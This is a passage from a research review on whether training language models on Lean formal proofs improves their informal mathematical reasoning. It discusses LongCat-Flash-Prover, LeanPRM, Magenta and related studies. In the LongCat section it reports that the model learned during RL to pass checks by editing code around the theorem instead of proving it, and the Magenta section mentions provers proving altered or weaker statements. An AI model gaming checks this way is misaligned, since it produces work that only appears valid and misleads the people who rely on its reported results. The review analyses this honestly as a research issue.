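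The 3 points might also come from the prover recovering an ability it already had. RL on Lean raised Goedel-Prover-V2's tool-call score from 4.6% to 18.1%, although the training didn't target tool calls, and Chung and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the two versions differ. Self-play gives a model even more opportunity to recover, because the conjecturer has to follow written instructions to earn a reward, and a prose score could rise for this reason alone.

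Suppression can also hide a real gain. If Lean self-play teaches a model some mathematics but makes it less inclined to answer in prose, a test right after training could show no change or a loss. Researchers can check for this by giving the general model, the prover and the self-play version the same short round of fine-tuning on prose solutions, and testing all three before and after. If the self-play version is ahead of the prover only after fine-tuning, self-play probably taught it something useful that the first test didn't detect. If the two end up level, self-play probably added little to the model's informal mathematics.

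Self-play may do little harm to other abilities, because the solver learns from its own proofs. But STP and SGS both started from specialized provers, so most of the damage could have happened before self-play began.

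## What do models trained on both formal and informal mathematics show?

If training only on Lean damages a model's other abilities, developers can train it on Lean and prose together. Some models trained this way are good at both, but that doesn't show transfer, because a model can learn two subjects without either helping the other. To show that Lean training improves informal mathematics, a mixed model has to beat an otherwise identical model trained without Lean data. If the two score about the same, the Lean data did no harm. Without that comparison, the scores show only that one model can have both abilities.

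Llemma (2023) and InternLM-Math (2024), two early open models for mathematics, were trained on both prose and formal proofs. More recent models train on far more Lean, and some also use RL with Lean as the checker.

### How Meituan trained LongCat-Flash-Prover

The Chinese company Meituan released LongCat-Flash-Prover in March 2026 and describes it in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026). The model has 560 billion parameters, of which about 27 billion are active at a time. Meituan's team divided formal mathematics into three tasks, each with its own expert model:

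- The auto-formalizer translates a prose problem into a Lean statement. Lean checks the syntax, and a language model judges whether the meaning is still the same.
- The sketcher breaks a theorem into lemmas. It proves the theorem from the lemmas but leaves the lemmas unproved.
- The prover writes a complete proof, or proves the lemmas in a sketch.

For the coprimality problem from the 1959 olympiad, a sketch might look like this:

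```lean
lemma key (n : ℤ) : 3 * (14 * n + 3) - 2 * (21 * n + 4) = 1 := by
  sorry

theorem no_common_factor (n : ℤ) :
    IsCoprime (21 * n + 4) (14 * n + 3) :=
  ⟨-2, 3, by linarith [key n]⟩
```

The sketcher has to find the identity, and the prover only has to replace `sorry` with a proof of it. Sketching is therefore the task most like planning a proof on paper, and transfer to natural language seems most plausible there.

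The system first tries the method that takes the least compute. The prover makes several attempts at a whole proof. If they all fail, it uses Lean's feedback to revise the one with the fewest errors. The sketcher gets only the problems that remain unsolved.

An older Meituan model first translated problems into Lean, and LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, the company's general reasoning model, wrote solutions using Lean tools. The team then fine-tuned an early checkpoint of the general model on the results. The fine-tuned model replaced those two models and produced new data for several more rounds of SFT and RL.

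The team also mixed in what it calls a large amount of general data, covering conversation, science, coding, tool use and other subjects, to preserve the model's informal abilities. Some of this came directly from the fine-tuning data for LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601. But the RL tasks the team lists are all formal: translating a problem into Lean, sketching a proof and completing one.

Around step 80 of RL, the share of proofs that passed jumped because the model had learned to exploit a gap in the checks. The checks made sure the theorem was unchanged, but the model could still edit the code around it, for example by adding its own commands and definitions. Of 1,024 proofs the model wrote at step 100, 97.9% compiled, but only 27.9% passed a stricter check of the code. The team added this check to the reward and resumed training from step 80. By step 96, only 69.8% of the proofs compiled,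 but 48.7% passed the stricter check. Without the stricter check, much of the later training would have rewarded tricks that are useless in Lean and in prose.

### LongCat-Flash-Prover's informal scores

Meituan's team compared the finished prover with LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 on eight informal benchmarks. The first five test competition-style mathematics, GPQA-Diamond tests graduate-level science, and the last two test programming.

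| Benchmark | Thinking-2601 | Prover | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 99.6% | 97.7% | −1.9 |
| HMMT 2025 | 93.4% | 90.8% | −2.6 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 78.6% | 77.3% | −1.3 |
| AMO-Bench, English | 61.6% | 62.2% | +0.6 |
| AMO-Bench, Chinese | 56.8% | 57.3% | +0.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 80.5% | 79.2% | −1.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 82.8% | 81.8% | −1.0 |
| OJBench | 42.2% | 41.8% | −0.4 |

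The prover in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* did worse than the general model on six of eight informal reasoning benchmarks, and scored 0.9 points lower on average on the five in mathematics. These scores support the paper's description of the two models' informal performance as comparable. They don't support the claim, also in its introduction, that the prover makes "a significant leap" over the general model in informal as well as formal reasoning. The paper later concedes that training on formal reasoning seems to cause some loss in informal reasoning, and calls the loss acceptable.

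Even the loss is uncertain. Each model made 16 attempts at each of 30 AIME problems, and the scores match 478 correct answers out of 480 for the general model and 469 for the prover. All nine extra mistakes could come from a single problem. If each of the eight differences in the table were equally likely to be positive or negative, at least six would be negative about one time in seven.

The general model was almost perfect on the AIME, which left little room for a large improvement. AMO-Bench is much harder, but the prover gained only about half a point there, and the two gains come from English and Chinese versions of the same test. The prover scored lower than the general model on IMO-AnswerBench, which also left plenty of room for improvement.

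LongCat-Flash-Prover seems to have preserved its informal reasoning rather than improved it. Goedel-Prover-V2, by contrast, nearly stopped making tool calls after supervised fine-tuning on formal data alone. Meituan's use of general data in training LongCat-Flash-Prover may explain the difference, but that model is also more than 17 times as large, and none of its eight informal benchmarks tests tool calls. The mathematics benchmarks require only final answers, not proofs in prose.

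### What else differs between the two models

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Lean, because the two models share a starting checkpoint but not their later training. LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 went through RL in multiple domains, with an emphasis on tasks that require tools, according to the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026). The prover's slightly worse performance on informal problems may be due to missing this RL rather than to any harm from Lean. Lean RL could even have made up for part of what the prover missed, in which case there was some positive transfer that the scores don't show.

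It is also possible that Lean contributed nothing to the prover's good informal scores. The prover learned from solutions written by LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 and from some of the same general data, and imitating a strong model can pass on much of its ability.

The general model had some Lean training too. Meituan's team notes that its Thinking models already had formal abilities, although their RL did not train these further. The comparison is therefore between a model with a lot of Lean training and one with less.

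It's also unclear how much the prover itself improved at Lean. The paper's tables of theorem-proving scores don't include LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, but an earlier general model, LongCat-Flash-Thinking, scored 81.6% on miniF2F at pass@32. The prover scored 84.4% when it wrote whole proofs without tools, and 93.9% with sketches and Lean's feedback under a similar limit on attempts. On PutnamBench, adding sketches and feedback raised its score from 4.9% to 28.9%. The comparison with the earlier model is rough, partly because the team corrected some faulty benchmark statements before testing the prover. But if most of the formal gain depends on having Lean available, there is little gain for an informal test without Lean to detect.

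To measure what Lean contributed, Meituan would need to train the same early checkpoint on the same general data, but with ordinary mathematics in place of the formal data, and make the same substitution in RL.

### Strong Lean and strong prose in one model

*Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) describes the earlier general model, which also has 560 billion parameters but had simpler Lean training. The team trained a smaller model to translate competition problems into Lean, and solved some of them with existing proving tools. A language model then wrote a thinking process for each statement and its proof, and the team fine-tuned a prover on the statements, thinking processes and proofs. The team used expert iteration on the remaining problems to produce more examples, then added the whole collection to the general model's SFT data.

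In this method, the thinking process is written after the proof. Lean's check determines which proofs enter the data, but it can't select for thoughts that lead to better proofs, as it can when a model writes the thought first and RL rewards both thought and proof. Any benefit to natural-language reasoning would have to come from imitating the synthetic thoughts or from learning the proofs themselves.

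The finished model did well in both languages, but so did models with much weaker Lean:

| Model | miniF2F, pass@32 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking | 81.6% | 90.6% | 83.7% | 69.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79.5% | 87.9% | 80.4% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5 | 51.2% | 94.6% | 84.8% | 70.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 27.0% | 85.5% | 76.3% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 26.6% | 92.5% | 83.8% | 71.5% |

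Qwen3-235B scores 55 points lower than LongCat-Flash-Thinking in Lean but slightly higher on all three informal tests, so a model doesn't need to be good at Lean to be good at competition mathematics in prose. This doesn't tell us whether training in Lean helps, because the five models differ in size, data and almost everything else. LongCat-Flash-Thinking shows that one model can be good at both, but it might have scored lower or higher on the informal tests without its formal data.

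Meituan's team ran a controlled test that compared training a small model with and without extra science, mathematics and programming problems that had long solutions. The extra data improved pass@1 by 27.7% on the 2024 AIME and by 9.3% on BeyondAIME. The team reports no such test for the Lean data, although it could have used the same small model.

When the team mixed several domains in one RL run, training on one often harmed performance on another. The team attributes this to differences in the domains' answers, including their length, which made successive batches too dissimilar. Adding Lean to an RL run could cause a similar problem, so a drop in informal scores wouldn't necessarily mean that the content of Lean training is harmful.

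To avoid the problem, the team trained three copies of the model, one for science and mathematics, one for programming, and one for tool use, and then merged their weights. For each copy, it calculated how much RL had changed each weight after SFT. It scaled these changes to a comparable size, dropped some at random, and removed those that went in the opposite direction from the majority. None of the copies specialized in Lean, so the results don't show what merging in a Lean specialist would do. But developers could test this with fairly little compute by training one more copy on Lean, merging the copies with and without it, and comparing the two merged models on prose problems.

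### Adding formal data to a fixed mixture

In *From Informal to Formal*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2025) came closer to a controlled test. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 separately on two general datasets, UltraChat and Tulu 3, then repeated each run with about 14,000 formal examples added. UltraChat consists of conversations on many topics, while Tulu 3 also focuses on skills such as mathematics and coding.

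| Training data | MATH | GSM-8K | BBH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 17.5% | 61.3% | 62.6% | 19.5% | 36.4% |
| UltraChat and formal data | 16.2% | 62.3% | 62.1% | 31.7% | 35.2% |
| Tulu 3 | 27.4% | 75.8% | 62.5% | 64.0% | 48.8% |
| Tulu 3 and formal data | 29.5% | 75.4% | 63.2% | 64.6% | 49.4% |

MATH and GSM-8K test mathematics (GSM-8K has simple word problems), BBH tests general reasoning, and the other two test programming. The results for mathematics are mixed, although Cao and colleagues write in the abstract that formal data also enhances mathematics, reasoning and coding. With Tulu 3, the formal data raised MATH by 2.1 points and lowered GSM-8K by 0.4, an average gain of 0.9 points. With UltraChat, it lowered MATH by 1.4 points and raised GSM-8K by 1.0, an average loss of 0.2 points.

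The gain on MATH is about 106 of the 5,000 test problems, which the choice of problems would not easily explain. But the loss with UltraChat is about 69 problems. Cao and colleagues report only one score for each mixture, so differences between training runs could account for both the gain and the loss.

The largest change is on HumanEval, where the UltraChat model went from 32 correct programs out of 164 to 52. Without that gain, the model's average would have fallen by about half a point instead of rising. Most of the formal examples require code, so they may have taught the UltraChat model, which was trained on conversations, to answer with usable code. That would explain why the Tulu 3 model gained only one problem on the same test. Better reasoning about programs should also have raised the UltraChat model's MBPP score, but that score fell.

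This experiment is also far from Lean self-play. Cao and colleagues took proofs from public software repositories and used GPT-4o to describe them in English. The proofs are mostly about verifying computer programs. About 81% of the proof segments used for training are in Coq, another proof assistant, and only 9% are in Lean. The rest are in three languages for specifying how software should behave. The model learned by imitating these proofs and received no reward from a checker.

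Cao and colleagues also did not add 14,000 examples of something else for comparison, such as Python programs or prose solutions, so even a consistent gain in mathematics might come from more training or from GPT-4o's descriptions. Performance improved slightly with one mixture and stayed roughly the same with the other.

The formal results suggest that the model learned a narrow skill. Training Llama on only the formal data raised its success rate from 1.2% to 29.6% at writing Coq proof segments from a description. But its success rate at filling a gap in the middle of a Coq proof fell from 4.9% to zero, even though the training data included more than 1,100 gap-filling examples across the five languages. Cao and colleagues suggest that such fine-tuning favours writing new text over filling in blanks. If the skill doesn't transfer to another Coq task, it is less likely to transfer to natural-language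 mathematics.

### Transfer in the opposite direction

Experiments on whether informal training helps with Lean offer indirect evidence. If formal and informal mathematics require mostly the same skills, training a model on informal mathematics should also improve its Lean proofs.

*MA-LoT* (2025) includes such an experiment with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, which could already write Lean. Training it on long chains of thought in natural language barely improved its pass@64 in Lean. Adding Lean examples with long chains of thought to the training raised the score markedly. This result is expected under the Lean-skill hypothesis, but the natural-language training may also have given the model better ideas that it couldn't yet express in Lean.

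Meituan's tests of general models show a similar divide. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were very good at translating problems into Lean. With eight attempts, Claude produced an acceptable statement for 93.5% of PutnamBench, ahead of LongCat-Flash-Prover without tools at 89.9%. But when Gemini had to prove the statements, it succeeded on only 1.2% of PutnamBench and 56.2% of miniF2F with 32 attempts, compared with 4.9% and 84.4% for LongCat-Flash-Prover without tools. Meituan's team concludes that skill in formal proving doesn't readily emerge from general reasoning or coding ability. That conclusion is about transfer from prose to Lean. Training in Lean may still improve reasoning in prose, since transfer need not be equally strong in both directions.

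*FATE* (2025), a set of algebra benchmarks, scores both the Lean proofs that models write and the natural-language reasoning that precedes them. Every model's natural-language reasoning was correct far more often with one attempt than its Lean proofs were with 64. General reasoning models were significantly better at natural-language mathematics than specialized provers. But the provers started from different models than the general ones did, so Lean training may still have improved their natural-language reasoning.

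*FATE* also reports that models reasoned better in prose when the prompt didn't also ask for a Lean proof. A prover that prepares for Lean by habit might therefore do worse on a prose problem than its mathematical ability allows. When researchers test a mixed model's informal reasoning, they should ask only for an answer or a prose proof, and check that the model doesn't start planning Lean code.

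### Solving prose problems through Lean

Formal training might also help with informal problems if a system first translates them into formal statements. *Let's Reason Formally* (2025) describes HybridReasoning, which turns a question into a theorem that some object exists. For example, "Which number x satisfies 3x + 2 = 11?" becomes the claim that such an x exists. A formal reasoner must then supply the number 3, which the system extracts as the answer.

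This removes one difference between Lean and ordinary problem solving, since the statement no longer contains the answer. But a careless translation can make the problem trivial. If the question asks for the value of an expression and the translation only claims that some number equals it, the proof can name the expression itself as that number.

HybridReasoning scored 89.8% on MATH-500 and 84.3% on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. It beat a natural-language-only baseline in every subject of MATH-500 and solved some problems that were relatively hard for natural-language models. This suggests that a formal reasoner can have useful mathematical knowledge that a natural-language reasoner lacks. But the system uses the formal reasoner during the test, so its scores aren't evidence of transfer to natural language. They do suggest testing a Lean-trained model on the same problems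 in natural language and in Lean. If it solves a problem only in Lean, it has learned some mathematics that it doesn't yet use when reasoning in natural language.

### Borrowed statements and invented ones

Unlike self-play, most mixed training starts with mathematics that the model did not generate. Cao and colleagues used proofs written by people. Meituan's two models trained mainly on problems that software had translated from prose into Lean. These models generated their own proofs, as in expert iteration, but the original problems limited what they practised.

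LongCat-Flash-Prover is a partial exception because its sketcher invents lemmas, but each lemma has to help prove a given theorem, so the sketcher can't move to unrelated subjects as a conjecturer can. The team controlled difficulty by choosing among existing problems. It saved unsolved problems for later rounds and removed those that the model solved every time in at least two consecutive rounds. The sketcher therefore had no reward for difficulty to exploit, unlike the conjecturers in STP and SGS.

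*MUSTARD* (2024) is closer to self-play in that a language model creates the problems, by combining mathematical concepts. The model then writes one solution in prose and another in Lean. Specialists inspected 100 examples that Lean had accepted and 100 that it had rejected, and found that the accepted ones were of significantly higher quality. This supports using Lean to select training data that includes prose. It's weaker evidence about the prose alone, because the specialists also judged the Lean code and whether the two versions matched. The accepted problems may also have been easier.

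A model can also write informal proofs by translating Lean proofs. *Chain-of-Reasoning* (2025) includes a prompt for this, which asks that the translation follow the same reasoning but make sense to readers who don't know Lean. If a model is trained on these translations and improves at informal mathematics, the gain may come from imitating the prose rather than from practice in Lean. As a control, researchers could train a model on the translated proofs alone.

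Even if training on translated problems improves reasoning in prose, training on self-generated ones may not. Proving a translated olympiad problem gives a model practice in the kind of mathematics that informal tests contain, but a conjecturer's statements may drift away from it, like the long disjunctions that appeared in SGS without a guide. Self-generated problems do have an advantage, because they can continue to provide practice after a model has solved all the translated problems within its reach. Researchers would have to train one mixed model on translated statements and another on self-generated ones, with the same prose data for both, to find out which effect matters more for reasoning in prose.

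### Why frontier models cannot settle the question

The most impressive mixtures of prose and Lean now come from frontier models. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing open problems, produced by the then-unreleased Astra. Quartz (2026) reported that the accompanying manuscript ran to 249 pages and that OpenAI also released Lean proofs of all ten results, none containing `sorry`.

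The Lean proofs are good evidence that the formal statements are true, but they don't show how the model learned to find the arguments. Astra might have learned much of its mathematics by proving theorems in Lean and then used it in prose, or it might have learned mathematics mainly from prose and Lean mainly as a language for writing it down. Either kind of training could lead to the same manuscript and Lean files. If a system finds an argument in prose and formalizes it afterward, the Lean proof shows that the argument could be made precise, but not that formal training helped the system find it.

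Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. Ten solutions in 12 attempts would suggest much greater ability than ten in 1,000. But even a known success rate would measure only how good Astra is at mathematics, not how much Lean contributed.

The same difficulty applies to the manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026. For them to be evidence of transfer, OpenAI would have to disclose how much Lean went into the model's training, at which stage, and who or what wrote the statements. Meituan has described all of this in some detail for LongCat-Flash-Prover, but the effect on natural-language reasoning is still unclear because there is no matching model without the Lean training. OpenAI would also have to publish a comparison with such a model.

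## Can Lean's verdicts be used to improve prose proofs directly?

Training a model on Lean is an indirect way to improve its prose proofs. A more direct way is to check prose arguments with Lean and use the results as training data or feedback. The model then works only on informal mathematics, and Lean is used only for grading.

The most developed example is a process reward model, which is trained to judge each step of a solution and not only its result. Training one requires a label for every step. PRM800K has about 800,000 such labels from human annotators, on solutions to short-answer problems, but labeling long proofs this way would be very expensive. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, October 2026) presented a method that gets the labels from Lean.

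### How LeanPRM labels a prose proof

The method starts with about 17,800 theorem statements, most of them from two public Lean collections, NuminaMath-LEAN and Lean-Workbook. For each statement, a general model (usually Claude Sonnet 5) writes a proof in numbered steps. Every step pairs a sentence of ordinary mathematics with the Lean code that carries it out. Here is a slightly shortened example from the collection, a proof that 2t ≤ 1 + t² for every real number t:

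| Prose | Lean |
|---|---|
| A square is never negative, so (t − 1)² ≥ 0. | `have h1 : (t - 1) ^ 2 ≥ 0 := sq_nonneg (t - 1)` |
| Expanding gives (t − 1)² = t² − 2t + 1. | `have h2 : (t - 1) ^ 2 = t ^ 2 - 2 * t + 1 := by ring` |
| Therefore t² − 2t + 1 ≥ 0. | `rw [h2] at h1` |
| Rearranging gives 2t ≤ 1 + t². | `linarith [h1]` |

The model gets one try and no feedback from Lean, so it can't repair its mistakes. The errors in the collection are ones it made while trying to prove the theorem, not ones it was asked to make.

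Lean then checks the code. If all of it passes, and a second model call confirms that the prose matches the Lean, every step gets the label "correct". If a step fails, the steps before it count as correct, and that step and all later ones count as incorrect. If the model had expanded (t − 1)² as t² − t + 1, `ring` would have failed and steps 2 to 4 would have counted as incorrect.

In ordinary Lean training, `nlinarith` can hide an error like this. LeanPRM instructs the model not to use such tactics to prove the main argument in one step, so Lean checks most claims in the prose separately.

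Like LeanPRM, *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean's feedback on individual tactics and treats everything after the first failure as invalid. But it uses this feedback to reward a model for writing Lean, whereas LeanPRM attaches the verdicts to English sentences and then discards the Lean code.

### How reliable are the labels?

A Lean step can fail even when the sentence beside it is right. In one attempt, the model had to show that 2ᵈ − 1 divides 2ⁿ − 1 whenever d divides n. It correctly used the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but referred to the library theorem in a form the installed version of Mathlib didn't accept.

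The second model call is supposed to catch these cases. It may repair the syntax once without changing the mathematics. Otherwise, it assigns the failure to one of ten classes, six for mathematical errors and four for problems with the formalization.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested the labels by having Claude Opus 5 judge the prose proofs without seeing how they were labeled. It disputed only one of the 52 proofs labeled "correct", but found no error in 20 of the 47 labeled "incorrect". The team then removed every proof whose first failure was in one of the four formalization classes. The two largest mathematical classes remained, but even there Opus 5 judged 26 of 60 failed steps to be sound. The team thinks most of these 26 were correct and failed in Lean for formal reasons.

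Lean's acceptance is good evidence that a matching prose step is right, but its rejection is much weaker evidence that the step is wrong. Labels based on Lean's verdicts would probably be worse if the model writing the proofs were less fluent in Lean than Claude is, because more of its failures would be unrelated to the mathematics.

The final collection has 10,634 proofs, 6,370 correct and 4,264 incorrect, with 152,005 labeled steps. Most of the incorrect proofs come from NuminaMath-LEAN and most of the correct ones from Lean-Workbook. A model could correctly judge about 84% of the proofs from these two sources just by recognizing the problem's source. To remove this shortcut, the team repeated proofs during training so that correct and incorrect ones were equally common within each source.

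### How the verifiers were trained

The main verifier is Qwen3-4B, a general model with 4 billion parameters, after RL on this collection. It reads a theorem and the prose steps, but never the Lean. It writes out its reasoning, labels each step and gives a verdict on the whole proof. Its reward is

$$r = 0.7\,R_{\text{step}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{verdict}}$$

R_verdict is 1 if the overall verdict is right and 0 if it isn't. When a proof contains an error, R_step is the share of correct steps that the verifier labels as correct, multiplied by the share of incorrect steps that it labels as incorrect. Suppose the last two of six steps are wrong and the verifier flags only the last. Then R_step is 1 × 0.5, the verdict is right, and the reward is 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65. Because of the multiplication, a verifier that labels every step as correct gets an R_step of zero on this proof. When a proof has no errors,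 R_step is 1 only if the verifier labels every step as correct.

For comparison, the team trained two more copies of Qwen3-4B with the same RL method and the same number of updates. One learned from PRM800K's human labels. The other learned to solve problems, with a reward for correct final answers. Each benchmark below has its own scoring method, so only scores in the same row are comparable:

| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained to solve problems | Trained on PRM800K | Trained on LeanPRM |
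|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 48.3 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 33.6 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 74.9 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 41.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 52.4 | 57.0 | 66.4 |

The verifier trained on LeanPRM beat the one trained on PRM800K on four of the five benchmarks. The win on LeanPRM-Bench is the least convincing, because its 200 proofs come from the same process as the training data and probably contain the same kinds of labeling error. The wins on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench are better evidence, because those benchmarks use AI-written olympiad-level proofs and labels from other sources.

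On ProcessBench, the PRM800K verifier scored 8 points higher than LeanPRM. The short solutions in that benchmark resemble the PRM800K verifier's training data. ProcessBench also counts a missing justification as an error only if it makes the solution invalid, whereas LeanPRM counts any unjustified step as an error. The team suspects that this difference explains most of the gap but hasn't tested it.

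The gains over the untrained model are harder to interpret. The untrained model scored 37.1 on Hard2Verify, where accepting every proof would score 50. It probably gave many answers in the wrong format, which count as wrong. The PRM800K verifier also learned the required format, so it is the fairer comparison.

The copy trained to solve problems improved its accuracy on a validation set from 30.0% to 47.5%, but it got no better at checking proofs. So even if Lean self-play made a model better at solving prose problems, the model might not get better at finding errors in prose.

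### Labels or practice on proofs?

LeanPRM's advantage over PRM800K may come from the proofs it contains rather than from Lean's labels. PRM800K contains solutions that end in an answer, and a verifier trained on proofs should do better on benchmarks made of proofs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects, because they didn't train a verifier on the same proofs with labels from a language model.

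Labels from Claude Sonnet 5, which wrote most of the proofs, could well be as good as Lean's. Without special training, Sonnet scored 80.7 on IMO-GradingBench, well above the trained verifier's 66.4. If a verifier trained on Sonnet's labels did as well as the one trained on Lean's, Lean would have contributed little. If it did worse, that would be good evidence that Lean's verdicts contain information about prose that is hard to get elsewhere.

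### Choosing the best of several proofs

A verifier can improve a system's output by choosing among several proofs. The team tested this on IMO-GradingBench, which has about 33 human-graded proofs for each of 30 problems. They drew 16 proofs per problem and had the verifier choose one that it accepted. The LeanPRM verifier chose a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the PRM800K verifier and 32.4% for a random choice.

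The gain over random choice was 3.5 points, or about one more problem out of 30. The gain grew with the number of proofs to choose from, but only up to eight. The test left the proofs unchanged, so it doesn't show that Lean's labels can train a model to write better ones.

### Systems that use formal tools while answering

Other systems use Lean, or a model trained on it, while they answer a question, so their scores aren't evidence of transfer. These systems still show how much formal tools can help, and how a system can go wrong when the Lean statement doesn't match the question.

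HybridReasoning, the system in *Let's Reason Formally* that restates questions as existence theorems, beat Qwen3-8B working only in prose by 4.6 points on MATH-500 and 4.8 points on AMC problems at pass@16. But a language model extracts the system's answer from the prover's chain of thought rather than from its Lean proof, so the system can return an answer whose proof Lean would reject. *Let's Reason Formally* concedes that the system doesn't make proper use of Lean's ability to verify.

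None of HybridReasoning's three stages checks that the Lean statement matches the original question. A general model rephrases the question as an existence claim, and a second model translates that claim into Lean. A mismatch may do little harm, since the prover tends to solve the prose question first. In one test, the prose problem was to prove that 4x³ − 7y³ = 2003 has no integer solutions, but the Lean statement was about an unrelated volume formula. The prover still gave a correct prose argument, using remainders after division by 7, before the Lean statement made its reasoning confused.

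The gain therefore seems to come partly from the prover's prose. When the researchers replaced the prover, a Kimina model, with Qwen3-8B, the AMC score fell to 80.72%, a loss of three problems out of 83. This doesn't show that Lean training improved the prover's prose, because the prover wasn't trained from Qwen3-8B. When Liang and colleagues compared a Kimina prover with the model it was trained from, the prover did slightly worse.

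Magenta, which Leang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MAGENTA*, introduced in September 2026, relies much more on Lean's verdicts. It combines existing models without training any of them:

1. A reasoner solves the problem in prose and gives an answer.
2. A formalizer writes a Lean statement that includes this answer.
3. A language model acting as a judge compares the statement with the question and rejects it if, for example, a condition is missing. It has to accept a faithful statement even if the answer is wrong.
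4. A prover tries to prove the statement, using the prose solution as a plan.
5. If the proof fails, the judge decides whether the mathematics or the Lean code is at fault. Only a mathematical fault sends the problem back to the reasoner.

One problem from the 2026 AIME asks how many functions from {1, …, 6} onto itself return every element to its starting point after six applications. The reasoner misread six as seven and answered 1. The Lean statement correctly said six but used the reasoner's answer, so it was false. The prover then wrote a proof about seven applications, which Magenta's checks don't allow because the theorem has to stay unchanged. The judge attributed the failure to the mathematics, and the reasoner found the correct answer, 396, on its second attempt.

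To measure how much checking the statement matters, Leang and colleagues ran Magenta on the 30 AIME problems with and without step 3. The system verified 19 answers with the step, all correct, and 11 without it, five of them wrong. In three of those five, Lean had accepted a proof of a weaker claim or one with the answer built in. The paper calls the result a "soft certificate" because the judge is a language model and can make mistakes.

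Magenta reportedly solved all six problems of the 2026 IMO with a 7-billion-parameter reasoner, K2-Horizon-7B. The system also included a 119-billion-parameter prover and a 375-billion-parameter model that checked the final solutions. The reasoner revised its mathematics an average of 5.7 times per problem. When the researchers withheld Lean's error messages and had the system start afresh each time, it verified only one of the six problems in 8 to 16 attempts. Lean's feedback can evidently help a system correct its prose reasoning, but the reasoner's weights don't change, so it doesn't get better from one problem to the next.

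A verified Lean proof also didn't guarantee a complete prose solution. Leang and colleagues added the final check because the informal explanations didn't always match what Lean had verified. They describe writing a prose solution that fully matches the Lean proof as a separate challenge.

### Checking proofs in a formal style without Lean

Some of the benefit of formal proofs may come from their structure. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that keeps this structure without using Lean. A language model rewrites a prose proof as a set of modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in natural language. The model checks each module separately, assuming that the results the module cites are correct, and then combines its objections into a verdict on the original proof.

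In a flawed solution to a 2024 IMO problem, for instance, one result established that a set S can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma treated this as meaning that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since S could contain 1 and −2. The mistake is easier to spot when the earlier result appears beside the argument that misuses it.

A single run of the method found 66% of the 24 errors that expert referees had identified in 16 research-level proofs. The same model found 54% when it judged the original proofs directly, a difference of about three errors. With either approach, roughly three quarters of the objections were valid. The method also did better than direct judging on a larger set of 100 research papers with known errors, but both missed about 40% of the errors even after eight runs. Checking each module separately takes more model calls, so some of the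 advantage may come from extra compute.

In tests on Hard2Verify, rewriting the proof helped even when the model then judged the whole proof at once. LeanPRM's proofs also have small steps that each make one claim, so its verifier may have benefited from practice on well-organized proofs as well as from Lean's labels.

The rewriting can also misrepresent the original proof, as translation into Lean can, and no compiler checks the rewritten version. Barkallah and colleagues use a language model to compare the two versions, and they correct any differences. They have not trained models to write proofs in this format, which they leave to future work.

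### From checking proofs to writing them

LeanPRM trains a model to check proofs, not to write them. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest that their verifier could provide the reward for training a prover, but haven't tried it. DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025) used a learned verifier to train a model to write proofs in natural language. An experiment could do the same with a verifier trained on Lean's labels, then have people grade the resulting proofs.

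Two other studies cited by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues use formal verification to train models that write prose. *Theorem Prover as a Judge* (2025) uses Lean's verdicts on whole solutions to select fine-tuning data, and *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (2026) uses formal verification as a training signal for natural-language reasoning. *Theorem Prover as a Judge* doesn't cover open-ended proofs, so it doesn't test whether Lean's verdicts can teach a model to write such proofs.

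None of this shows that Lean self-play improves prose on its own. LeanPRM takes its theorems from existing collections and its proofs from Claude, which was already good at both prose and Lean. In STP or SGS, the solver is rewarded only for Lean code, so the reward doesn't encourage it to write a clear sentence for each step or to make the sentence match the code.

Self-play could be adapted to produce this kind of data. The conjecturer would supply new theorems, and the solver would write its proofs in paired steps. Failed attempts, which STP's solver doesn't learn from, could then become examples of prose errors. But a language model would still have to check that each sentence matches its code and that each failure comes from a mathematical error, and the audit of LeanPRM shows how often a model can get the second check wrong. Researchers could test whether the pairing helps by running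 self-play twice from the same checkpoint, once with paired steps and once with Lean alone, and comparing the prose proofs the two models write.

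## What would transfer imply for self-improvement grounded in a verifier?

Most reasoning in natural language has no reliable automatic checker. If practice in Lean improved it, a model could get better at tasks that nobody can grade by practising tasks that a computer can. The argument for this kind of self-improvement has four steps:

1. Lean is hard to fool about whether a proof is valid, so its reward is reliable.
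2. A model can generate new statements without limit, so it never runs out of practice.
3. The reasoning skills that the model learns in Lean carry over to natural language.
4. Verified practice can therefore improve reasoning that no machine can check.

Some versions add a feedback loop, in which better reasoning in prose also helps the model prove more in Lean.

### Szegedy's early version

Szegedy (2020) argued in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* that a system could learn general-purpose reasoning by translating natural-language mathematics into a formal language and proving it there. In a July 2019 draft, he predicted that machines would surpass humans at general reasoning within the next decade, and said that building a superhuman mathematician this way was the best chance of getting there.

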